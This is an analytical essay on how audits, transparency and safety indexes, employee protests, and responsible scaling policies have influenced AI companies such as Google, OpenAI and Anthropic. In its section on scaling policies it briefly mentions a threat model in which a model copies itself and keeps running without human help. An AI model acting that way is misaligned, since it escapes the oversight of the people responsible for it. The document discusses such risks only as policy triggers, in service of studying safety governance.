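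Others then used the figures. About 45 AI researchers signed an open letter asking Amazon to stop selling the software to police, as Computerworld reported in *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon's Rekognition*. A group of Amazon shareholders cited the first audit in a similar request, and then-Senator Kamala Harris cited it in letters to federal agencies. San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, restricted the technology. In June 2020, IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon paused police use for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until Congress passed a law.

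The companies made these announcements during mass protests over racism in policing, which probably explain the timing better than a two-year-old audit does. But campaigners had been asking for the change before the protests, and the audit had given them numbers that could be collected without Amazon's permission.

### Scoring companies on what they publish

Outsiders can't answer most questions about an AI company with a test like this. They can't question a model to find out what data went into it or how much the company paid the workers who labelled that data. A group of researchers based mainly at Stanford therefore began to score companies on how much they disclose. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2023) covered ten developers of foundation models, which are large models that can serve many different purposes.

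The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. They fall into three groups, covering what goes into a model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model itself (such as its abilities and risks), and what happens after release (such as who uses it and for what). A company earns points for disclosing information, so it could score highly even if the information reveals terrible practices.

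The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025.

The researchers searched for public information themselves for the first edition, but asked companies to report on their own practices for the second. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) records that 14 of the 19 developers contacted supplied reports, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Much of the rise in the average score came from information that companies first made public in these reports. This is quite good evidence that the index influenced them, since the researchers asked for specific facts and got them. But the average now covered only companies that had agreed to take part, and governments were also preparing disclosure rules, such as those in the EU's AI Act. The researchers credited the index "in tandem with other interventions".

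*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes the later fall in scores as a loss of the earlier progress. The scores aren't directly comparable, because the researchers changed the test. They added indicators on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor that use. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

The newcomers alone are unlikely to explain an 18-point fall. If nine companies had kept the 2024 average of 58, four new ones would have had to score almost zero to bring the overall average down to 40. Harder indicators may explain much of the rest, but the averages can't show how much. To find out, someone would have to compare how the companies in both editions answered the questions that stayed the same. Until then, the fall is weak evidence that any particular company became more secretive.

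In the 2025 edition, the five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all ranked near the middle. The researchers suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, a ranking may stop a large company from becoming much more secretive than its rivals, but it won't do much to make the whole group more open.

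### Grading safety practice

Safety advocates want more than disclosure. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to grade how responsibly companies behave. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published this fourth edition in July 2026.

The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Most of the evidence came from public documents, press reports and other groups' tests. The institute also emailed each company a survey of 35 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblowing policies. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades.

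| Company | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. More careful companies may be more willing to answer questions about safety, but answering also gives the experts more to credit, and they can mistake silence for neglect. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether the company completed the survey and whether it endorsed a statement against building superintelligence, which the institute had organised in October 2025. A company can therefore lose marks for declining to help the institute or for disagreeing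 with it about policy.

Mistral, a French company, told AFP that the assessment framework did not suit how it develops models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral lets users download and modify many of its models, so it has less control over them after release than OpenAI has over ChatGPT. Its objection is therefore fair for some indicators, such as the one on stopping users from training a model's safeguards away, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey.

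The institute admits that it can't check what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are true. It left out some important subjects, including how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose this information.

It is hard to find a safety practice that a company changed because of the index. The best candidate is publishing whistleblowing policies. OpenAI was the only company that had published one at the time of an earlier edition, according to *Ocjene sigurnosti umjetne inteligencije vodećih tvrtki*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine *Bug*. By July 2026, Anthropic had published one too. Companies could already earn credit in the index for such policies, so the change fits what the institute wanted. But other groups had also been campaigning on whistleblowing, and a California law protecting whistleblowers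 at large AI developers took effect in January 2026. In the index, the institute doesn't take credit for the change.

Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth has other explanations. It published a fuller safety framework as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, and some of the experts noticed a change in its attitude after its leadership changed. Small changes in the grades are also unreliable because the institute had added an expert to the panel and two indicators to the scorecard, on safety incidents and military use.

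The survey has had a clearer effect on disclosure. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) announced for the institute that five companies had taken part in the December 2025 edition, and called this a first. Five also answered in 2026, but xAI, which had answered before, did not. Answering is voluntary, and a company that expects a bad grade has less reason to do it.

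### Visible faults that are expensive to fix

The face-analysis audit got a clearer response than either scorecard, which fits the idea that publicly naming companies works when outsiders can measure the problem. But companies have also failed to fix some very visible problems. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous. Anyone can see such changes by comparing versions of a safety policy. The institute's experts sharply criticised the retreat and asked the companies to restore the pledges.

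The cost of the remedy probably matters at least as much as who can measure the fault. Microsoft could fix its face-analysis software within months, and the fix improved a product it was trying to sell. A pause in development brings no such commercial benefit. The three cases don't show which factor matters more, because the fault that outsiders measured best was also fairly cheap to fix. A better test would be an audit of a fault that outsiders can measure precisely but that would be expensive for the company to fix.

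The companies' answers can also reveal things that no outside test would find, such as how long a company's own staff had been using a model before anyone outside tested it. For the 2026 index, OpenAI disclosed that external testing had finished only "after some period of broad internal use". The institute has asked OpenAI to assess the risks before its staff start using a model widely. OpenAI can ignore this request or leave the question blank next time, but its critics can now object to a specific practice that the company itself has described.

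## Staff pressure at Google and OpenAI, 2018 to 2024

Employees know more than outsiders and can refuse to work, and an AI company can't do much without them. Between 2018 and 2024, staff at Google and OpenAI used both advantages, with very uneven results. Google gave up a military contract, and OpenAI stopped threatening to take equity from people who left. But Google's promise not to build weapons lasted less than seven years, and OpenAI's directors failed to remove its chief executive even though they had the legal power.

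### Google's drone contract

In September 2017, Google agreed to supply AI to Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme. The software labelled buildings and other objects in drone footage to help Air Force analysts identify targets. Google kept the work quiet for months. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, employees leaked information about it to the media and signed an open letter after the story came out. Managers told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million, but The Intercept (2019) reported that senior executives had hoped it would grow to $250 million a year.

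In their letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive (reprinted in IT-Online, 2018), the employees demanded that Google cancel Maven immediately, and that it adopt and enforce a public policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had already assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The employees answered that once the military had the software, it could easily use it to help with those tasks. They also warned that the contract would damage Google's "ability to compete for talent".

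More than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the Maven contract, and at least a dozen resigned (Fortune, 2018). More than 700 academics backed them in a separate letter (The Intercept, 2018). This was close to the boomerang pattern, though most of the pressure came from inside the company. On 1 June 2018, Greene told the cloud staff that Google would not seek another Maven contract when the current one ended in March 2019. According to Android Authority's *Google to end controversial military AI work after employee backlash* (2018), she said the backlash had been bad for the company. Wakabayashi and Shane (2018) wrote in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* that Google hoped to prevent a rebellion.

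The protest is by far the best explanation for the decision. Staff had asked for it in writing two months earlier, no law required it, and the Pentagon still wanted the work done. But Google let the contract run to its end and didn't withdraw completely even then. In March 2019, a senior executive told staff that another company would take over some of the work and run it on Google's ordinary cloud computing service.

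Google only partly met the demand for a weapons policy. A few days after Greene's announcement, it published a set of AI principles. They ruled out surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and weapons or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate ...". Staff had asked for a much broader ban, on all warfare technology. Pichai said Google would continue non-combat work with the military. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out that he didn't specify how anyone would hold the company to the principles.

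### Gebru's dismissal and the end of the weapons pledge

By 2020, Timnit Gebru, who had co-written the 2018 audit of face-analysis software, was co-leading Google's Ethical AI team. That year she and several colleagues submitted a conference paper on the risks of large language models, including racial bias and energy use. Google told her to withdraw it.

Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* published both sides' emails. Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, told staff that the authors had given reviewers a day's notice instead of the required two weeks, and that the paper left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and that managers would not tell her who had objected. She asked for the reviewers' names and exact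 comments as conditions for staying. Google said it had accepted her resignation. Gebru said Google had fired her over an email to a women's group at the company, Fortune (2020) reported.

In that email she in effect recommended the boomerang to her colleagues. She told them to stop writing internal documents, because nobody would act on them, and to think about "what types of pressures can also be applied from the outside". She believed the Congressional Black Caucus, a group of US legislators, had forced technology companies to start reporting their diversity figures.

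More than 2,600 Google employees signed a letter supporting Gebru, and members of her team asked Pichai to reinstate her. Google refused. In February 2021 it completed an inquiry but kept the findings private (Axios, *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry*, 2021). Dean apologised for how Google had handled her departure. Google also promised to streamline its review of research papers, tie some executives' pay to diversity goals and take more care over sensitive departures. On the same day, it fired Gebru's co-lead, Margaret Mitchell (Kahn, *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, 2021). Google had been investigating Mitchell for sharing files with outsiders.

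These were real concessions, but they did not give researchers the right to publish work their managers disliked. Google had lost one contract by dropping Maven, while giving in to Gebru would have weakened its control over what its staff could publish about its products.

The weapons pledge lasted until 4 February 2025. In *Responsible AI*, Google said that there was now a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead in AI. It replaced the pledge with a promise to assess whether the benefits of particular work substantially outweighed the risks. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came a few weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. Google could drop the pledge by editing a web page because no contract or statute required the company to keep it.

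A 2026 dispute suggests that staff had also lost leverage. Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter opposing classified military work, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Google kept the deal and told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military.

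In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a former employee who resigned over Maven says Google has since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made protests harder to organise. Layoffs across the industry have also made staff easier to ignore. Refusing the Pentagon has become riskier too, since several rivals have accepted similar terms and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk when it refused them.

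### The attempt to remove Sam Altman

Google's staff had to persuade managers who could overrule them, but at OpenAI in 2023 the people with concerns included directors who could dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board still controlled the business.

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, chief scientist and director, had been worried about Sam Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He wrote the board a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, another director, later testified that the board acted on a pattern of behaviour involving honesty and resistance to oversight, rather than on any single event. Altman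 told the same court that he was honest and trustworthy. A third director, Tasha McCauley, testified that the board doubted it could trust what Altman told it at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

The board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with it. By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated him (The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023). Investors sided with the staff, and Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion in OpenAI that year, had promised jobs to everyone who left. The signatories mentioned this offer in their letter (quoted in Neowin, *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*).

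The signatories also wrote that the board had told managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". One of them, the researcher Noam Brown, warned publicly that there would soon be "no OpenAI left to govern", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). Sutskever also signed, and testified in 2026 that he had done so to save the company. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

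The directors could legally choose a new chief executive, but they couldn't make staff work for that person. Many staff probably knew little about the complaints against Altman, since most of the detail came out in court more than two years later. Those who did know might still have preferred keeping Altman to seeing the company collapse.

The dispute was only partly about safety. The directors complained about honesty and oversight, and did not ask for a particular test or a delayed release. But a board can't enforce a safety policy if it doesn't know what the company is doing, so their defeat also mattered for safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she had worried that the new directors lacked similar safety experience.

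### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, four months before the board crisis, OpenAI set up a superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It made the team an unusually large promise of 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years.

OpenAI didn't say how much of the promised fifth of its 2023 chip supply the team would get in any one year. That fifth would also become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips. Nobody outside OpenAI could see which teams were using the chips.

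Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He also complained that safety had come second to "shiny products" (quoted in Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*). Unnamed people familiar with the team told the press that OpenAI had turned down its requests for chips and never came close to providing the promised 20%. Sutskever left the same month, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. At the end of 2024 it also dissolved the AGI Readiness Team, where Campbell worked on preparing for AI that matches human abilities. Managers offered her the chance to find another job at OpenAI, but she saw no opening for the work she wanted to do and left.

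If the press accounts are right, this was decoupling. Sutskever's break with Altman may have deprived the team of its most powerful supporter. But OpenAI also needed chips to train and run its products, and the team might have lost the competition for them even without the board crisis.

### How OpenAI tied equity to silence

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, which vested, or became theirs, once they had worked there long enough. When people left, the company gave them an agreement to sign that forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives or to admit that the agreement existed. According to the *Vox* reporter Kelsey Piper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

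Under the agreement, a safety researcher whose managers had refused to listen stood to lose a great deal by going to outsiders. The problem also stayed hidden, because the people who knew most about the agreement had usually promised not to mention it.

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement, even though he expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He still had to protect confidential information, but he could criticise the company and explain what he stood to lose by not signing.

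*Vox* exposed the terms in May. Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* records that he wrote that he hadn't known about the provision, that it should never have been in the exit documents, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed". Former employees then gave *Vox* company documents. One was a letter telling a departing employee to sign within 60 days to keep the equity. Others, which Altman had signed, gave the company broad power over employees' equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but they made it hard for OpenAI to explain the terms as a single clause included by mistake.

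Within about a week of the first article, OpenAI began writing to former employees. It told them that it had not cancelled their vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would not enforce the ban on criticism, though ordinary confidentiality duties stayed in force.

This change has the clearest cause of any in this period. OpenAI acted within days of the exposure and withdrew the exact terms *Vox* had described. Its lawyers may also have doubted that the terms would survive in court, but that doesn't explain the timing. The change should also be harder to undo than Google's weapons pledge, because former employees have the new promise in writing and could present it in court.

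### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, including Kokotajlo, and two from Google DeepMind. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, so the company's new promises had evidently not made them feel safe. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

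- Companies would not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested pay.
- Staff would have a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
- Companies would support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
- Companies would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

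The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was too narrow because it focuses on illegal acts, and many of the dangers they worried about were not yet regulated. In the last principle, they asked companies to give up some control over their secrets. William Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, explained that not all confidential information is a trade secret. A trade secret would help a rival copy a system, but companies also keep confidential their internal discussions and details of safety measures that give them no competitive advantage.

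OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial" and would continue to engage with governments and others, but it didn't accept the principles. It had already given up the threat to vested equity before the letter appeared, so the letter didn't cause that change, although some signatories had helped to bring it about. OpenAI's later whistleblowing policy and California's whistleblower law are both consistent with the letter's aims, but other campaigners wanted them too. No leading company has publicly promised to tolerate the disclosure of confidential information as a last resort.

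### Do companies give way because they fear losing staff?

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued in late 2026 that public criticism of AI companies had achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort behind it. He thought this was partly because many people in the companies want to do the right thing, and partly because the companies fear that if staff decide they work for "the bad guys", it will be harder to keep them and to hire more.

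*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) argued that workers have bargaining power when they can harm their employer and withstand the harm to themselves if the two sides can't agree. AI specialists were scarce, hard to replace and able to find well-paid jobs elsewhere. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had himself advised researchers to "vote with their feet". But Belfield also noted that few technology workers belonged to unions, many had signed non-disclosure agreements, and universities were training more AI specialists, which could weaken the position of those already in the field.

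Maven fits well with the argument that companies yield to staff pressure because they fear losing talent. Staff told Google that the contract would hurt its hiring, and Google gave it up. OpenAI's exit agreements fit too, since a company that pays in equity needs recruits to trust that they will keep it. Gebru's case fits less well, because Google refused to reinstate her despite thousands of signatures in her support. Fear of losing talent doesn't always protect employees from dismissal either. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026.

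The board crisis is the most awkward case for anyone who hopes to use staff pressure to improve safety. About 97% of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, a far larger share than in any of the safety protests at either company, but they wanted to bring back the chief executive. Microsoft's job offer made the threat believable. Staff could move together and keep working for Altman, so they would have given up much less than someone who resigns in protest usually does. Kokotajlo, by contrast, expected to lose most of his family's wealth, and Leike's resignation didn't save his team.

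Staff pressure promotes whatever the hardest-to-replace employees want, which may have little to do with safety. Wiblin's argument is strongest when people outside the safety team share its complaint and would leave over it. Companies also respond to fear of losing customers or being sued, and to their leaders' consciences, and it is hard to tell from these cases how much each motive mattered. Altman, for example, may have been embarrassed about the exit terms as well as worried about recruitment.

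### What the demands would have cost

The size of the protest is a poor guide to the outcome. The cost of giving way explains more.

| Demand | What giving way would cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the Maven contract | $9 million and the hope of larger contracts | Google let the contract lapse |
| Never build warfare technology | A whole line of business | Google made a narrower pledge and dropped it in 2025 |
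| Reinstate Gebru | Some control over what staff publish | Google refused, but apologised and changed some procedures |
| Replace Altman | Most of the workforce | The board lost within five days |
| Give the superalignment team 20% of computing power | Chips that could train and run products | OpenAI disbanded the team within a year |
| Stop using equity to silence former staff | A threat that OpenAI said it had never carried out | OpenAI withdrew the threat in about a week |
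| Let staff publish confidential warnings as a last resort | Some control over company secrets | No leading company has publicly agreed |

OpenAI could fix the exit agreements without delaying a product or paying anyone more. It only had to promise not to take away what departing employees had already earned. The superalignment team, by contrast, needed managers to repeatedly choose it over other teams for four years, and any manager could refuse a request for chips without publicly breaking the company's promise to the team.

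The evidence was also much easier to understand. Anyone who read the 60-day deadline could see the threat, and Altman could not plausibly defend it. Showing that OpenAI had broken its promise on computing power would have required internal records and an agreed way to count the 20%. The directors' case was harder still, because a pattern of misleading behaviour takes many incidents to prove, and they tried to act on it before staff had seen the evidence.

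The number of people with a stake in the outcome also mattered. Every employee with vested equity had a reason to object to the exit terms, including those who thought fears about AI were overblown. Extra chips for safety research would have helped one team and left fewer for everyone else.

A safety team could make some broad demands more like the successful one. It could ask for a fixed number of chip-hours each quarter, and a written explanation whenever managers refuse them, instead of a share of computing power over four years. Staff could then prove a broken promise with a single document. But the chips would cost just as much, so a company with a strong commercial use for them might still refuse.

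## The spread and weakening of company safety policies

OpenAI's promise to its superalignment team was a single percentage that nobody outside the company could check. Safety policies are public, longer and more exact. An external evaluator proposed the idea in 2023, and within about two years most leading AI companies had published such a policy. Adopting one put little constraint on a company at first, because no model was yet dangerous enough to trigger the strictest rules. As models improved, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all loosened the part of their policies that could have forced them to stop.

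### A promise with conditions

In September 2023, METR was still called ARC Evals, and it had been advising several organisations on what it called responsible scaling policies. Anthropic published its own on 19 September. The evaluator explained the general idea a week later in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). A policy of this kind works roughly as follows:

1. The company names a dangerous ability that its models might acquire, such as helping someone with little training to make a biological weapon.
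2. It tests its models for early signs of that ability.
3. It lists the safeguards that a model with the ability would need. For biological weapons, these include reliable limits on what users can get the model to do, and security good enough to stop thieves from copying the weights.
4. If a model gets too close to the threshold before the safeguards are ready, the company delays its release or stops training more capable models.

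Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic (2023) put its own models at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or if it succeeded at half of the tasks in a test of its ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It promised to pause training or delay a release whenever it couldn't meet the requirements for a level. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to British government proposals, called this promise perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the policy.

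METR wanted the idea to appeal to people who disagreed about the danger. Those who feared a catastrophe would get a halt if tests found a dangerous ability, and those who thought the fears overblown could expect the tests to find nothing. METR also wanted outsiders to be able to check whether companies were keeping their promises, and asked companies not to change their policies hastily or secretly. It expected voluntary promises to fall short and said it did not intend them to replace regulation.

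METR's proposal would allow a company to continue development without adequate safeguards if its rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. A company using this exception would have to tell its staff, its board and the government that it was doing so and that its own development was no longer safe.

### How the idea spread

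METR's influence on the first policy is unusually well documented. In the policy, Anthropic thanked METR, then called ARC Evals, for "substantial advice and collaboration", and in the announcement it credited the group with originating the framework. Anthropic gave this credit when it adopted the policy, which makes it much better evidence than a campaigner's later claim.

The reason other companies followed is less clear. OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) credits its own example, but governments were asking for much the same thing. The White House collected voluntary safety promises from AI companies in July 2023, and Britain asked companies to publish their safety policies before the summit it hosted that November.

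At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, when governments would meet again in Paris. Four more signed later. They agreed to define an unacceptable level of risk, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. METR's February 2025 list of published policies included those from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi. Several had appeared within days of the Paris deadline, which suggests that the deadline mattered at least as much as Anthropic's example. By METR's December 2025 comparison, twelve companies had a policy. Mistral also signed at Seoul but had still not published a framework in July 2026.

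Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition for staff also spreads safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Once a few do, he says, the other companies "become much more interested" in it. This fits the evidence from Google and OpenAI that companies worry about losing talent, but Amodei doesn't name a practice that spread this way. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi points out that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it is known for, so rivals may overestimate how much the practice matters.

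### From voluntary policies to law

Legislators then began to require what the companies had promised. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre in Oxford, describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The table shows how much outside evaluation each set of rules requires.

| Rules | What a large developer must produce | Outside evaluation |
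|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 (voluntary) | A published safety framework | Companies consider outside results where appropriate, and explain what part outsiders play |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | A published framework, and a report with each new model | Companies disclose how they use outside evaluators, but need not use any |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Much the same as in California | No required audit |
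| EU code of practice, 2025 | A framework and a report on each model for the EU's AI Office | Required for the most powerful models, with exceptions |
| Illinois's SB 315, 2026 | Much the same as in California | Independent audits required |

Signing the EU code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the AI Act. The code lets a company skip outside evaluation in two main cases, when the model is no riskier than one the company has already shown to be safe, or when the company has searched early and openly for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception could matter a good deal because there are few qualified evaluators.

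*A view from DC*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, identifies the audit requirement as the main difference between the Illinois bill and the California and New York laws. Those two laws require companies to have a safety policy but let them decide most of its content. California can fine a company that breaks its own published framework, which makes the company's promises more credible but also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to recommend promising less.

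### What the companies took back

In 2023, Anthropic had not worked out what ASL-4 would involve. It promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", and more specifically to have tests for ASL-4 ready before it trained an ASL-3 model. This was meant to stop the company from building a model before deciding what would count as too dangerous.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the promised definition of ASL-4 was missing. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had changed the system in October 2024. It later added that the current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. That policy lacked the detailed tests for warning signs that Anthropic had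 originally promised. Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up copy on its website but not in the main summary of revisions.

By then, the other two companies had made their promises depend on what their rivals did. In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind had planned to pause development or release, or take extra precautions, if a model neared a dangerous threshold before the safeguards were ready. In February 2025, it recast its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. It reasoned that one company's precautions would not protect society if others took none.

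OpenAI's 2023 framework allowed it to release a model only if safeguards had brought the risk down to "medium" or below. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced this scoring system and reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and still protect its models better than the competitor did.

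Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026. It had described its previous *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated Anthropic's own plans from a more ambitious list of safeguards that it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and promised to follow them only in some situations where it could be confident that its competitors were doing so too.

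Anthropic gave several reasons. If it paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and it would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. It said the thresholds had also turned out vaguer than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial could give better evidence, but more powerful models would be available before it finished. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, that found no one could yet secure a model's weights against the most capable states.

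When Anthropic weakened its safety commitments, it agreed in return to tell outsiders more about what it was doing. It promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and, for sufficiently capable models, to let independent experts review an unredacted or lightly redacted copy. METR was already reviewing such reports as a pilot.

### Was the revision reasonable?

The original policy did change practice. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic built filters that check users' questions and the model's answers, and it switched them on in May 2025 although it was not sure the model needed them. Publishing a policy and testing for dangerous abilities have also become routine at the leading companies, helped by the new laws. These parts of the norm are fairly close to being internalised. The promise to stop was never that close, and no company in this account had to give up a model because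 of it.

Mistral's unfulfilled pledge at Seoul is a better example of decoupling than the Anthropic case, which fits the term poorly because Anthropic rewrote the rule before it had to choose between obeying and breaking it. Rewriting the rule was more honest, but it also meant that critics could no longer quote the old promise as current policy.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR word its 2023 proposal and later joined Anthropic, defended the revision in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi treated the revision as a matter of trust because Anthropic had abandoned commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

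Anthropic discovered that its thresholds were vague when it tried to use them, and it was reasonable to revise the policy in response. Competition is a weaker excuse, because everyone involved had foreseen it in 2023. In a footnote to its first policy, Anthropic had even said it would not lower a model's safety level just because rivals' models were equally dangerous, to avoid a "race to the bottom". It could have kept its promise to pause and added METR's escape clause, which would have required it to declare its own development unsafe if it went ahead without adequate safeguards. Instead it gave up the promise in advance, even though it said the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The risk reports may partly serve the purpose of such a declaration, since Anthropic has said they will describe any gaps between its safeguards and its recommendations for the industry.

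A weaker promise does not always lead to weaker practice. In late 2026, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Anthropic presented the delay as voluntary. But if a company pauses only when its leaders think it wise, outsiders can't predict when it will pause again.

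### What outsiders could do about a changed promise

Outsiders could see policy changes but could not stop them. Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy on its website, most with a marked-up copy showing the edits. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions in under three years, four of them issued after the February rewrite. The website has no marked-up copy for the February rewrite, so readers have to compare the two texts themselves.

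Anthropic's board must approve changes to the company's safety policy, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold itself to its mission. Obsolete reported in 2025 that the trust was behind schedule in appointing directors. It was supposed to have appointed three of the board's five by November 2024, but six months later the company listed only four directors in total.

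California's SB 53 gives a little protection against weakened policies. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can sue over a breach of the framework, but members of the public can't. The law also doesn't stop a company from replacing a strict rule with a looser one. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance document for its legal duties, so a promise that appears only in its scaling policy may not be enforceable.

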